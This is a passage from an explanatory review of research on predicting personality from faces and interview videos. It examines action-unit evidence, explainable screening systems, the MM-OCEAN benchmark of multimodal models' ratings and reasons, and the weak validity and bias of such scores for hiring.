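Evidence on head position comes mainly from emotion recognition, a related task. In tests by Hu and colleagues, a specialised emotion network correctly classified 62.7% of faces turned by up to 15 degrees, but only 57.4% of those turned by more than 45 degrees. The accuracy of OpenFace 3.0 fell less, from 60.2% to 58.6%. Action-unit detectors may also be less accurate on turned faces, and they could make different errors on men and women, on older skin or on faces with beards. Average F1 scores can hide these differences.

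A weak correlation for a rare movement may also reflect poor detection of that movement. *OpenAHBU* reports that larger detection models were often no better than smaller ones, and suggests that the larger models fit the frequent action units too closely and neglect the rare ones.

### Testing whether the network uses a movement

The most direct test is to take a neutral face, raise the intensity of AU12 (the smile movement) in steps from 0 to 4 and record the network's score at each step. If the score rises steadily, the network responds to something in that edit. Changing AU12 alone is difficult, since an image generator will probably also raise the cheeks and narrow the eyes. Measuring all the action units before and after the edit would show any such changes, preferably with two different detectors so that the result doesn't depend on the errors of one.

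A similar comparison can be made without editing, between frames of the same clip, when the network scores each frame separately. If scores are higher in frames where AU12 is stronger, gender, face shape and furniture can't be the reason, because they don't change within 15 seconds. Speech and head position can change, so a careful researcher would compare frames in which the person isn't speaking and the head position is similar.

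Researchers can also intervene inside the network. Let h be the list of pooled unit responses for a face, and let the final layer compute the score s = w · h. One first finds the direction v, with length 1, in which h changes most closely with AU12. One then removes this direction:

h′ = h − (v · h) v

The score changes by

s − s′ = (w · v)(v · h)

If w · v is zero, removing the smile direction v from h does not change the prediction, even if a researcher can read the smile from h precisely. In an invented example, two networks have the same internal values, h = (0.9, 0.4). The first value measures the smile, so v = (1, 0).

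| | Weights w | Score before | Score after removal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | (0, 0.5) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Network B | (0.3, 0.5) | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

Both networks contain a perfect smile detector, and an overlap test would find it in both. Only Network B uses it.

This test can also be confounded. If women smile more in the data used to find v, removing v may also remove some information about gender. The researcher should check whether gender can be predicted as accurately from h′ as from h. Removing random directions of the same length would show how large a change to expect from any such intervention.

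A simpler test is to set a single unit to zero. In the design that Ventura and colleagues started from, the final layer receives the average and the maximum of each unit in the last convolutional layer, so ten weights connect unit 108, the best match for AU12, to the five traits. Setting that unit to zero and recording the change in all five scores would have shown whether it matters to the predictions. The paper reports neither these weights nor such a test, so its evidence supports the claim that some units correlate with facial movements, but not the claim that the scores depend on those units.

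Statistical control is the weakest of these methods. It involves predicting the network's scores from AU12 together with gender, age, head position, brightness and the amount of speech, and checking whether AU12 still helps predict them. This can rule out a specific rival explanation, such as gender. But it can't account for attributes nobody measured, and it removes only part of the influence of attributes whose measurements are noisy. A remaining effect of AU12 could also be due to AU6, which usually accompanies it.

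### Models that receive action units as input

Some recent models take action units as input, so the researcher knows which facial measurements they receive. *Enhancing Personality Recognition by Comparing the Predictive Power of Traits* (Ansari, Escalera and colleagues, 2026) uses UDIVA, a set of recordings of 134 people talking or playing games in pairs. Its model receives 35 action-unit signals from OpenFace 2.0, along with gaze, head position and sound from both people. It predicts self-reported personality, not observers' impressions.

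When Ansari and colleagues trained the model on the five trait scores, its predictions had a correlation of about 0.71 with the questionnaire results. When they trained it on the answers to the 60 individual questions and then averaged its predictions into traits, the correlation rose to about 0.95. This is surprisingly high for predictions from nonverbal behaviour, and each of the ten test groups contained only about 13 people. The inputs were the same, so the improvement came from the change in labels. The experiment doesn't isolate the contribution of the action units, because they always appear together with the other signals.

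The model also converts each signal into frequencies, which describe how fast it varies. Lips that open and close several times a second indicate speech, so the model could use AU25 (lips part) to measure how much somebody talks rather than what emotion they express.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Multimodal Personality Recognition via Facial Action Unit-Text Semantic Fusion*, predict trained raters' scores for 644 people in recorded interviews. They pick about four high-motion moments per video and extract action units from seven frames around each. GPT-4o turns the action unit values into a written description of the facial movements. A second language model receives this description and a transcript of the answers, and a final layer computes the trait score.

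Before this, a search program selects one of the 2¹⁷ = 131,072 possible combinations of the 17 action units. It favours small sets that recur in repeated searches and allow a simple network to predict well. Zhang, Shan and colleagues state that this criterion isn't meant to approximate the full system's performance. An action unit's selection is therefore weak evidence that the final model relies on it.

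Combining transcripts with descriptions of facial movements reportedly predicts personality better than using a single type of input. If so, the descriptions contain information that the transcripts lack. This would be better evidence that facial movements are useful than a correlation with one action unit. To test whether the trained model uses the descriptions, one could swap them between people while keeping the transcripts unchanged, and measure how much the predictions change.

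*OpenAHBU* also contains a personality model, trained on First Impressions, that can take extra input from the toolkit's other functions. The toolkit's developers checked in advance which functions improve the results of others. Action units are among the inputs allowed for predicting depression, but the only extra input allowed for apparent personality is the category of expression, such as happiness or anger. This suggests that action units added little to what the personality model could already extract from the face video. The model may still use facial movements, because the video shows them.

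A model whose only visual input is action units can't respond directly to lipstick, skin colour or a bookshelf. But if OpenFace measures a beard or a shadow as a lowered mouth corner, the error enters the model's input, and the model may score people differently because of their beard or lighting.

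## Do interpretable models and written reasons explain better?

Researchers can also build a system that explains its own scores, through either a calculation that people can follow or written reasons, instead of examining a finished network. ChaLearn ran a competition on this in 2017. According to Escalante and colleagues, entrants first had to predict whether the crowd workers would invite the person in a clip to a job interview, and then justify each recommendation in a text that a recruiter could understand.

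Seventy-two participants registered, but only four teams submitted valid predictions and only two completed the explanation stage. These were BU-NKU, which had also won the prediction stage, and a team from Delft University of Technology.

### A sentence from a decision tree

Kaya, Gurpinar and Salah (2017), in *Multi-Modal Score Fusion and Decision Trees for Explainable Automatic Job Candidate Screening*, present BU-NKU as an end-to-end system for explainable screening. Its first part computes features of the face, scene and voice, and a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose outputs it averages) converts preliminary predictions from these into trait and interview scores. The second part produces the explanation from the five trait scores alone:

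1. It marks each trait as high or low, depending on whether the score is above the training-set average.
2. A single decision tree, trained on the workers' interview choices, sorts the person by these marks until they reach a leaf, which is either "invite" or "don't invite".
3. A program converts the path into a short text by fixed rules, and adds a picture of the face and a bar chart of the scores.

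In one published example, the system rejects a woman, placing her at a "don't invite" leaf of the tree. Agreeableness is at the root, and hers is low, which leads to a half of the tree where only three of eight leaves are invitations. On the other traits, in the order the tree ranks them, she is high on neuroticism (scored in reverse, so she seems emotionally stable), high on conscientiousness, low on extraversion and high on openness.

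The generated text attributes the rejection to low agreeableness and extraversion despite high scores on the other three traits, which matches the path through the tree. It adds that this combination probably "does not leave a genuine impression for job candidacy". Nothing in the tree measures how genuine a combination of traits seems. The closest measure is the agreeableness label, which records who seemed more authentic, but the text also treats her high openness as part of the problem. The remark is the developers' interpretation, and a recruiter can't tell it apart from what the system computed.

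The text ends by stating that most of the impressions came from her face, and conscientiousness mainly from her voice. It doesn't identify what about her face led to those impressions, so an applicant can't learn from it why she seemed introverted. BU-NKU describes a face with about 70,000 numbers, most of them measurements of texture over time and the rest statistics of a network's responses. The tree explains only the step from traits to recommendation, which needed little explanation because the trait labels almost determine the interview choice.

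Even that step is fragile, because the tree ignores how far a score is from the average. Suppose the average agreeableness score is 0.55, Anna has 0.54 and Ben has 0.56. They go to opposite halves of the tree, although the system's average error on this trait is 0.086. Escalante and colleagues' systems were also worst at distinguishing above-average from below-average clips on agreeableness, so the first split relies on the least dependable score.

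The tree is also a different model from the random forest that won the prediction stage. If the two disagree about a candidate, the text justifies a recommendation that the forest would not make. Escalante and colleagues report that the tree matches the workers' interview choice, reduced to yes or no, in 94.2% of cases. This is hard to reconcile with the 77.1% their best system reached on the same kind of decision for test clips. The higher figure may come from training clips, where the forest's trait scores would be unusually close to the labels.

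A second transparent model leads to different explanations of the same interview labels. Güçlütürk and colleagues fitted a linear regression to predict the interview label from the trait labels, and explained each decision by the two traits that contributed most to it. Conscientiousness had the largest coefficient (above 0.33) and extraversion the smallest (below 0.09). In BU-NKU's tree, agreeableness comes first and conscientiousness third. These results can both be correct, because a regression estimates the effect of each trait with the others held constant, while a tree starts with the trait that best separates the two groups by itself. When traits overlap this much, the "main reason" for a rejection can depend on the type of model.

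### Percentiles from a linear model

For the Delft system, Wicaksana and Liem (2017), in *Human-Explainable Features for Job Candidate Screening Prediction*, chose features that they could describe in ordinary language. According to Escalante and colleagues, there were four groups:

- 52 measurements of action units, the numbered facial movements, such as how often each occurred and how intense it was
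- three statistics of how much the face moved overall
- eight readability formulas applied to the transcript
- the number of words and the number of different words

The team included language because tests of general mental ability predict job performance better than personality does, and a person's vocabulary might indirectly reflect this ability. The readability formulas are a weak measure of mental ability because they were designed for longer written texts, while a 15-second clip contains about 40 words and usually stops mid-sentence.

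For each group of features, the system applies principal component analysis, which replaces correlated features with a smaller number of weighted combinations. A linear regression then predicts the score from these components, and the system averages the predictions from the four groups.

The resulting text is fairly long. For each feature, it gives the typical range, the person's value and their percentile among the 6,000 training clips. For example, one person spoke 47 words, which put them at the 62nd percentile, and the typical range was 0 to 90. According to the text, a higher value on this feature typically leads to a higher assessment.

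A reader can check such a statement by counting the words. But a percentile measures how unusual a person is, and somebody at the 99th percentile of a feature with almost no weight has gained or lost almost nothing from it. Because both steps are linear, the exact contribution of feature j within its group is easy to calculate:

contribution = v_j (x_j − x̄_j), where v_j = Σ_m w_m P_jm

Here x_j is the person's value, x̄_j the average, P_jm the weight of the feature in component m, and w_m the weight of that component in the regression. The Delft program takes a shortcut. It selects the two largest regression weights in each group, finds the features that dominate those components and reports whether they raise or lower the score. This can give the wrong direction, as an invented example for raised eyebrows shows:

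| Component | Weight in the regression | Weight of raised eyebrows in the component | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.6 | +0.30 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.40 | 0.5 | −0.20 |
| 4 | −0.40 | 0.5 | −0.20 |
| Total | | | −0.10 |

In an explanation based only on components 1 and 2, raised eyebrows would increase the score, but in the complete model they reduce it. The explanation of even a simple linear model can therefore be wrong if the program that writes the text leaves out part of the calculation.

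The larger problem is that the model predicts little. The next table shows accuracy on the interview score, with the error reduction calculated as before.

| System | Accuracy | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Constant predictor | 0.8817 | 0% |
| Word counts from the transcript | 0.8845 | 2% |
| Delft | 0.8877 | 5% |
| BU-NKU | 0.9209 | 33% |

Delft's system has about 5% less error than the constant predictor, close to the 4% reduction that Ventura and colleagues achieved for traits with action units alone. Its explanations could be correct about every feature and still reveal very little about why the workers preferred one candidate to another. BU-NKU is far more accurate, but its accuracy comes from the part of the system that its explanations don't cover.

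### What the jury could judge

The organisers invited experts in psychology, recruitment, machine learning and computer vision to rate the explanations from 0 to 5. The experts assessed a small set of clips, chosen to cover the range of trait and interview scores.

| Criterion | Question for the jury | BU-NKU | Delft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Is the text understandable and in proper English? | 4.31 | 3.33 |
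| Explainability | Does it give relevant explanations of the decision? | 3.58 | 3.23 |
| Soundness | Is it rational, and does it seem scientific or related to cues used in psychology? | 3.40 | 3.43 |
| Interpretability | Does it help in understanding how the model works? | 3.83 | 2.40 |
| Creativity | How original is it? | 2.67 | 3.40 |
| Mean | | 3.56 | 3.16 |

The organisers declared a tie. BU-NKU's largest lead was in interpretability, even though Delft's is the model a person could in principle recalculate by hand from start to finish. A short sentence about two traits is probably easier to take in than pages of percentiles.

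None of these scores measures whether an explanation was true of the model. The jurors saw only the clip and the explanation, so under "interpretability" they could judge only whether the text seemed to help. A true explanation could even score worse on soundness. If dim lighting had lowered a candidate's score, an explanation that mentioned it would seem unscientific, but an invented remark about averted eyes would not, because psychologists recognise that cue.

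A jury could indirectly test whether an explanation is true of the model. Jurors would read the explanation for one clip, then predict how the system's recommendation changes when an experimenter alters the clip, for example by removing the sound. If they predict no better than jurors who haven't read the explanation, it hasn't helped them understand the model. The experimenter could also show some jurors explanations from a different model that made the same recommendation. If jurors rated these as highly as the real ones, that would indicate that they respond to the writing rather than to its accuracy.

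### A glass box with opaque inputs

A glass-box model is one whose whole calculation people can inspect. Sogancioglu, Kaya and Salah (2021), in *Can mood primitives predict apparent personality?*, built one for First Impressions with only six inputs: the probabilities that a person's valence (pleasantness), arousal (excitement) and likeability are low, and the probabilities that they are high. Their model, an explainable boosting machine, adds up a learned curve for each input and some terms for pairs of inputs:

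score = f₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Suppose f₀ is 0.50 for extraversion, and a person's probable high valence adds 0.04, their arousal subtracts 0.01 and their likeability adds 0.03. The score is then 0.56, apart from any pair terms, and a reader can see how much each input contributed. Researchers can also plot every curve to see how the score would change with a different input.

The interpretable model's average error over the five traits was 0.098, compared with 0.119 for the constant predictor and 0.081 for the best system in the comparison. It reduced the constant predictor's error by about 18%, more than half of the best system's 32% reduction. Used alone, valence reduced the error by about 5%, arousal by 9% and likeability by 10%.

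*PersEmoN* reduced error by 18% using two emotion scores alone, possibly because the personality labels had shaped those scores. Sogancioglu and colleagues trained their mood classifiers separately, and neither valence nor arousal alone came close to 18%. They did not report a result for the two together.

But the difficult step happens before the glass box, in three classifiers that estimate valence, arousal and likeability from combinations of face, voice and transcript features. A deep network produces 20,480 numbers for the face features alone, which the researchers compressed to 2,138. If a person's extraversion score is low because of low valence, the glass box doesn't show why their valence was estimated as low.

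The labels for these inputs are also limited. Three Dutch-speaking men aged 21 and 22 rated 960 clips, and their agreement was modest, with kappa ranging from 0.23 for likeability to 0.37 for arousal, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On test clips, the classifiers chosen for the final model averaged 71% accuracy across the low, medium and high classes for arousal, 54% for valence and 50% for likeability, compared with 33% for guessing.

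Likeability is also a questionable explanation because its ratings may reflect the raters' biases. On a scale from 1 to 3, the three raters, all young men, gave women an average of 2.18 and men 1.94. Women under about 33 averaged 2.26 and older women 1.92. If an older woman's low conscientiousness score is explained by "low likeability", that neutral term may hide the raters' age bias. Likeability is also close to the general good impression that all five trait labels share, so it partly restates the prediction. Sogancioglu and colleagues caution against using such models directly to screen job candidates, and recommend them for training and for studying the assessors.

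### A language model's features without its words

GlanceFace, Chen and colleagues' network for predicting Myers-Briggs types, uses a multimodal language model, which can process images and text, but doesn't give reasons in words. The model, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, converts each face into a list of 2,048 numbers. GlanceFace feeds these numbers into a face network after each of its blocks, where they strengthen or weaken whole feature maps. The idea is that the language model has learned subtle, abstract concepts that a face-recognition network lacks.

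Chen and colleagues trained it on 568,675 photographs of 3,092 people and tested it on 216 others. It picked the right one of 16 types for 57 of them (26.39%), compared with 48 (22.22%) for the best of seven other networks. The basic network got 41 right. Adding the language model's numbers alone raised this to 42, and a training method that gives more weight to clear-cut labels alone raised it to 51. Both changes together raised it to 57.

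GlanceFace averaged 71.4% accuracy on the four either-or categories, against 69.3% for the best alternatives. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of always choosing the more common answer, which could be high. For sensing versus intuition, GlanceFace scores 76.9% accuracy and 85.8% F1. If three quarters of the people were on one side, always predicting that side would give 75% accuracy and 85.7% F1. GlanceFace does rank people better than chance, but accuracy alone overstates its ability.

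The explanations are the saliency maps described earlier, which hardly differ between traits. The language model's numbers affect every position of a feature map equally, so a saliency map drawn from the face network also can't show which part of the photograph those numbers came from. Chen and colleagues present the maps only as evidence about the model, not about any link between faces and personality.

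### Ratings, reasons and cues

General-purpose multimodal models can rate a person and state their reasons in the same answer. Kang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Prejudice*, built a benchmark called MM-OCEAN to test whether such ratings rest on observable evidence. They took 1,104 clips from the First Impressions test set and converted the crowd's scores into five levels, from very low to very high. Each of 27 models then had three tasks:

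- rate the five traits
- write reasons for the ratings, citing observations with their times in the clip
- answer multiple-choice questions about cues, such as when an expression changes or which trait a gesture supports

To create the questions, a language model first drafted short factual observations, such as that a person raised an eyebrow. Human annotators checked 45,609 drafts and accepted 78% of them unchanged. Other language models used the checked observations to write trait analyses and questions with six options each. The researchers dropped every question that two models could both answer without the video, leaving 5,320.

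Kang and colleagues count a clip as rated correctly if the model gets at least three of the five levels exactly right, and they count the cues as found if it answers at least half of the clip's questions correctly. Their "prejudice rate" is

PR = P(cues not found | clip rated correctly)

It averaged 51% over the 27 models. In only 10.4% of clips on average, a model rated the clip correctly, found the cues and also wrote reasons that a grading model scored at 7 or more out of 10. The table shows some of the results, in per cent.

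| Model | Correct trait ratings | Correct cue answers | Prejudice rate | All three succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.1 | 66.5 | 17.2 | 33.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.0 | 66.4 | 15.5 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.3 | 70.6 | 10.8 | 27.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.2 | 49.7 | 40.7 | 16.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.9 | 36.6 | 64.5 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 31.9 | 69.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.6 | 17.5 | 87.9 | 0.3 |

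The ratings look better than they are when compared with the 20% that Kang and colleagues give for random guessing, because "medium" is the correct level in 47.5% of cases. A program that always answers "medium" would match GPT-4o-mini and beat eight of the 27 models.

The models differ more in finding cues than in rating traits. Llama 4 Maverick rates traits about as well as GPT-5.5 but answers far fewer cue questions correctly, a difference that scoring only the ratings would not show.

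However, a high prejudice rate doesn't prove that a model rated people without evidence. If rating and cue-finding were unrelated, the prejudice rate would equal the share of all clips in which the model fails the cue questions. In the table, the prejudice rate does fall as cue accuracy rises. Showing a connection would require comparing the failure rate on correctly rated clips with the rate on wrongly rated ones.

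Some questions also require skills that a model doesn't need to give a rating. In one type, the model receives the coordinates of a small box and has to identify what is happening inside it. Average accuracy on these was 31%, compared with 65% for questions about the order of events. A person can notice that somebody is avoiding the camera without being able to give the coordinates of their eyes. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the prejudice rate may partly reflect how they designed the questions.

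In one of their examples, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash gave similar reasons for the same rating but disagreed about what a specific behaviour showed. Both rated a young man talking about video-editing software as low in extraversion, matching his label. GPT-4o cited his calm, measured tone and limited energy, and Gemini cited a low-energy voice, averted gaze and few gestures. The grading model scored these reasons 7.8 and 8.2, respectively. The models then had to choose the trait that his behaviour between 4.9 and 8.7 seconds best supports. In that segment, he looks down and to the left while talking. Gemini chose low extraversion, the official answer, while GPT-4o chose high conscientiousness, citing a careful thought process.

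GPT-4o's answer could be reasonable, since a person who looks away while speaking may well be thinking carefully. The official answer follows an analysis by a language model that already had the man's trait levels, so the question partly tests agreement with that model's interpretation.

### How a reason can be fluent without driving the score

MM-OCEAN tests whether a model can find relevant cues, but it doesn't test whether those cues produced the model's rating. A model could locate the averted gaze when asked and still have based its rating on the man's clothes or the light in his room.

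The way the benchmark was built shows how easily reasons can be written after a score is set. For each of the 1,104 clips and five traits, a language model was given the correct level and wrote a rationale for it. If an analysis didn't cite at least one observation, the software rejected it and requested a new one. This produced 5,520 written reasons with evidence attached. None of them influenced the ratings, which came from choices crowd workers had made years earlier.

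A model that explains its own rating can do the same. Language models generate text one piece at a time, each depending on what came before. If the score comes first, the probability of the whole answer is

P(score, reason | video) = P(score | video) × P(reason | video, score)

The first factor doesn't contain the reason, so the reason can't have affected the score. The second factor is higher for text that fits both the video and the score already given. Suppose dim light leads a model to rate someone's extraversion as low. The most probable continuation is a remark about a quiet voice or few gestures, because explanations of low extraversion usually mention such things and almost every clip contains something that fits.

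Asking for the reason first reverses the order:

P(reason, score | video) = P(reason | video) × P(score | video, reason)

The reason can now affect the score, but it doesn't have to, because the model still has the video when it produces the score. The dim light can influence both the reason and the score.

High marks from a grading model don't show that written reasons explain how a model reached its ratings. In MM-OCEAN, reasons scored 2.1 to 3.4 points lower when the ratings were wrong, which Kang and colleagues take as evidence that the scores reflect correctness and not just style. But the grader had the true trait levels, so it could mark down any reason that supported the wrong level. It did not have the video or any information about how the model being graded had arrived at the rating.

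Changing the input is a better test. If a model's written reason for a rating is a quiet voice, an experimenter can make the voice livelier, leave the picture alone and check whether the rating rises. The experimenter can also change something the reason doesn't mention, such as the lighting or the person's apparent gender, since editing faces has already changed such models' judgements. If the rating changes and the new reason still mentions only voice and gestures, the explanation has left out a cause.

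Two other tests don't require editing the clip. In the first, the experimenter gives the model the opposite rating, such as high extraversion instead of low, and asks it to justify that. If the model does so just as convincingly, the fact that its reasons sound convincing is no evidence that they produced the original rating. The second test is for models that write the reason before the score. The experimenter replaces the reason with one written for another person and lets the model continue to the score. If the score stays the same for most clips, even when the new reason supports a different level, it doesn't depend much on the written reason.

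## Can an explanation justify a high-stakes use of the prediction?

Suppose a network gives a job applicant a low score for conscientiousness, and an explanation that passes every test in the previous sections attributes the low score to a drooping eyelid. Lifting the eyelid in an edited video raises the score. The employer now knows what the network responds to, but no experiment on the network can show whether people with drooping eyelids do worse work. The explanation could therefore be accurate even if the network was wrong to lower the score.

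To justify a decision, an employer therefore needs evidence that the explanation accurately describes the network and that the score is valid, meaning it measures something relevant to the decision.

### Coaching, screening and exposing bias

Escalante and colleagues argue for these systems in their 2018 paper. Their research grew out of a project on "speed interviews" that aimed to coach applicants to present themselves better. They also expect automated screening to help recruiters early in hiring, and they hope to estimate the biases of human assessors. Under the heading "A word of caution", they say the system should "explain why the biased human assessor denied the job interview", rather than deny somebody an interview because of their face.

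Louis Hickman, a psychologist who studies automated interviews, describes them in Virginia Tech's *AI algorithms can add objectivity in assessing job applicants* as a potentially objective and consistent method that could make hiring fairer. A recruiter may judge the ninth candidate of the day differently from the first, while software applies the same calculation to both.

Each use makes its own demands on the score and the explanation.

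| Use | What the score has to measure | What the explanation has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Coaching a candidate | The impression that recruiters will form | Which change would improve that impression |
| Exposing an assessor's bias | The judgements of that assessor | Which attributes changed those judgements |
| Screening applicants | How well people will do the job | Why this person's score fell short |

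Networks trained on the First Impressions dataset come closest to what coaching requires because their labels record impressions, although the raters were online workers who imagined being recruiters. Candidates can ignore bad advice, which limits the harm it does, but good advice may amount to telling them how to satisfy the raters' prejudices.

A network can expose an assessor's bias only if it is trained on that assessor's decisions, and often no network is needed. The 2020 analysis found the clearest evidence of bias in First Impressions by counting the workers' choices by gender, ethnicity, age and attractiveness. An employer could do the same with its interview records. A network would be more useful for finding a cue that nobody had thought to count.

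In that analysis, Jacques Junior and colleagues also judge that automatic personality perception is probably inaccurate, and not ready for legal applications or "anything that determines opportunities for people, such as job interviews". They warn of threats to privacy and of mass manipulation. They support its use in social robots, health care, education and personal assistance, where a machine that forms impressions might interact more naturally. Three of the five researchers, including Jacques Junior, had also worked on the 2018 paper, so the caution comes from people within the field.

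### Photographs and questionnaires

In *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images*, Kachur, Osin and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network can estimate self-reported personality. They used data from 12,447 Russian-speaking volunteers, who had filled in a 75-item questionnaire and uploaded photographs of themselves. The volunteers were told to keep a neutral expression and wear no make-up. Software removed photographs that showed emotion, cropped the rest and converted them to greyscale. One network, trained on about two million other photographs, reduced each face to 128 numbers, and a second network predicted the five traits from those numbers. The researchers trained separate models for women and men.

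They then tested the models on 1,245 people whose data they had kept out of the training. The correlation between predicted and self-reported scores ranged from 0.14 for women's openness to 0.36 for men's conscientiousness, with a mean of 0.243. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the chance of ranking two random people correctly is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

A correlation of 0.243 gives 58%, the figure Kachur and colleagues report, and a correlation of 0.36 gives 62%. A coin flip would give 50%.

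The reduction in error is even smaller. A model that makes the best use of a correlation r reduces the typical error by 1 − √(1 − r²), which is 3% for 0.243 and 7% for 0.36. The published predictions are off by 0.89 to 1.04 standard deviations on average, which is worse than predicting the average score for everyone. That would be off by about 0.80 if the scores follow a bell curve. The paper compares its errors only with those of random guesses, which are off by 1.07 to 1.17.

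Kachur and colleagues write that assessing personality from faces can hardly replace traditional measures, and suggest using it where speed matters more than accuracy. They point out that the network does better than an average stranger, whose judgements have correlations with self-reports of between −0.01 and 0.29. They also argue that a weak predictor becomes valuable when an organisation uses it to make many decisions.

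An employer might gain a little across thousands of applicants, but the choice between any two of them would be close to random. Suppose that conscientiousness correlates at 0.20 with performance in some job, and that the photograph is related to performance only through conscientiousness. The best model's predictions, which correlate at 0.36 with conscientiousness, would then correlate at 0.36 × 0.20 = 0.07 with performance. An employer using the model would pick the better of two applicants 52% of the time.

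The correlations may not come from the shape of the face either. Participants chose which photographs to upload, and Kachur and colleagues concede that they can't separate the effects of facial structure from those of angle, slight expressions and remaining make-up. Age could also explain the correlations, since the participants were between 18 and 60. The paper doesn't compare the network with a model given only a person's age.

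### Three facts about a person

Pessanha and Sogancioglu (2022), in *ICCV 2021 Understanding Social Behavior in Dyadic and Small Group Interactions Challenge*, made that kind of comparison. They had entered a competition to predict self-reported traits from UDIVA, the recordings of people talking and playing games in pairs. One of their models received only a person's age, their gender and the number of sessions they had joined. They included the number of sessions because volunteering repeatedly takes time and social energy, so it might reflect personality.

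On the development data, this model had a mean squared error of 1.041, slightly lower than the 1.063 of the organisers' audiovisual baseline. Adding features from the recordings lowered the error to 0.993, but the improvement disappeared on the test data. Pessanha and Sogancioglu therefore submitted the three-fact model, which came third. They think the small, mostly well-educated sample may contain patterns that wouldn't hold for other people.

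A face reveals a lot about age and gender, so a network could predict conscientiousness by estimating how old somebody is. A faithful saliency map would then mark the skin around their eyes. A job applicant who saw the map would learn that the eyes mattered, but not that the employer had in effect scored their age.

Deep networks have not done much better on these recordings. Liao and colleagues found that none of the models in their benchmark accurately inferred self-reported traits. Only three visual models exceeded a concordance of 0.15, and most audio models were near zero. The best model for apparent personality reached 0.63. Ansari and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.95 for UDIVA in 2026, but this is so far above other results that it needs replication on a larger group.

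Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev (2021), in *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment*, reviewed 220 papers on predicting personality from digital records of all kinds, including text and phone data. Only 20% of the papers reported separate training, validation and test phases. Among these, the credible upper limits for correlations with self-reports were between 0.42 and 0.48, depending on the trait. By comparison, two different Big Five questionnaires usually correlate with each other at 0.6 to 0.9. Novikov and colleagues conclude that one can't readily treat a predicted trait as an estimate of the self-reported trait, or expect it to have the same relationship with life outcomes.

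### Interviews on video

Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, compared self-reports with observers' ratings. They collected 1,073 mock interviews in three groups, mostly with students and online workers, and measured the participants' words, voices, head positions and facial action units. They trained one set of models on self-reports and another on ratings by people who had watched the videos. A fourth group of 99 people did two interviews each, which showed how stable the scores were.

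| Models trained on | Average correlation, same group | Average correlation, other groups | Correlation between two interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | 0.12 | 0.07 to 0.09 | 0.46 |
| Observers' ratings | 0.40 | 0.34 to 0.41 | 0.50 |

Models can learn to reproduce impressions, at least roughly, and this ability carries over to new interview questions. They learned almost nothing about self-reports that generalised. Even the impressions were unstable, with a correlation of 0.50 between two interviews, so many applicants would be ranked differently if they repeated the interview.

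The observers' ratings agreed only weakly with the self-reports. The average correlation was 0.33 for extraversion and 0.09 for conscientiousness, a trait employers particularly value. A network that reproduced these observers' ratings perfectly would still predict self-reported conscientiousness very poorly.

Self-reports can be inaccurate too, since applicants may flatter themselves. Hickman and colleagues therefore also compared the scores with academic results. In one group, scores from models trained on observers' ratings accounted for 6% of the variance in school grades and 8% to 11% of the variance in mathematics test results. This is better evidence of validity than agreement with a questionnaire. But people who scored higher on extraversion or agreeableness did worse in mathematics, so a recruiter who preferred high scores on every trait would sometimes favour people who were weaker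 at mathematics.

Little of this evidence supports analysing faces. Words carried more than 80% of the weight in the models of agreeableness, emotional stability and openness. Facial movements and head position carried 9% of the weight for conscientiousness and 28% for extraversion. However, greater variation in AU12, the smile movement, predicted higher observer-rated extraversion in all three groups, which supports the link between smiling and impressions.

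A stronger test would use real applicants and their later performance. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* describes a study of this kind, but its models score competencies rather than personality, so its results can't validate a personality score.

### Photographs and careers

Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, tested trait scores against careers instead of questionnaires. They applied an updated version of Kachur and colleagues' algorithm to the LinkedIn photographs of 96,909 MBA graduates, then used a regression to estimate how the five scores related to pay in the first job after the degree. They called the combinations with the highest predicted pay "desirable" and compared the top fifth of people with the bottom fifth.

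| Pay gap between top and bottom fifth | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Without controls | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| With controls for race, age, attractiveness, photograph and school | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| Also comparing people in the same job category | 2.8% | 4.2% |

Random scores would also produce a gap, because the coefficients that define "desirable" come from the same data. Without controls, that gap would average roughly 1% for men and 2% for women, judging by the spread of men's pay. The gaps in the first row are clearly larger, so the scores contain some information about careers.

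The pay figures are also estimates, which a data company made from job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. The study can therefore show that people with certain faces tend to hold better-paid kinds of jobs, but not that they earn more than colleagues in the same position.

Gizmodo's *We're Doing AI Phrenology Again* raises the more basic objection that none of the graduates took a personality test. The scores might predict pay for reasons unrelated to personality. Guenzel and colleagues found that scores from LinkedIn photographs closely matched scores from student directory photographs taken, on average, eight years earlier. But the scores would also match if the algorithm responded to a stable facial feature, such as the shape of the nose, rather than to personality.

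A predictor of pay isn't necessarily a measure of merit. Guenzel and colleagues use race as a benchmark and report that, with the same controls, Black men in their sample earned 3.5% less than white men. That pay gap doesn't justify hiring by race. If employers have long favoured certain faces, a network can learn to predict who benefited, and using its scores in hiring would prolong the preference.

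The paper's position on hiring is inconsistent. In the March 2025 abstract, Guenzel and colleagues describe the scores as suitable for wide adoption in research and hiring, but in the introduction they say the study does not advocate using them in screening. They call the practice statistical discrimination "in its most fundamental form". They observe that even if an employer adjusted an algorithm to give equal results across races and genders, the employer would still be rejecting individuals for features they can hardly change. A disorganised person who becomes organised keeps the same face. In the 2026 abstract, they no longer call the scores suitable for hiring and mention only ethical concerns about their growing use there.

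### The charge of physiognomy

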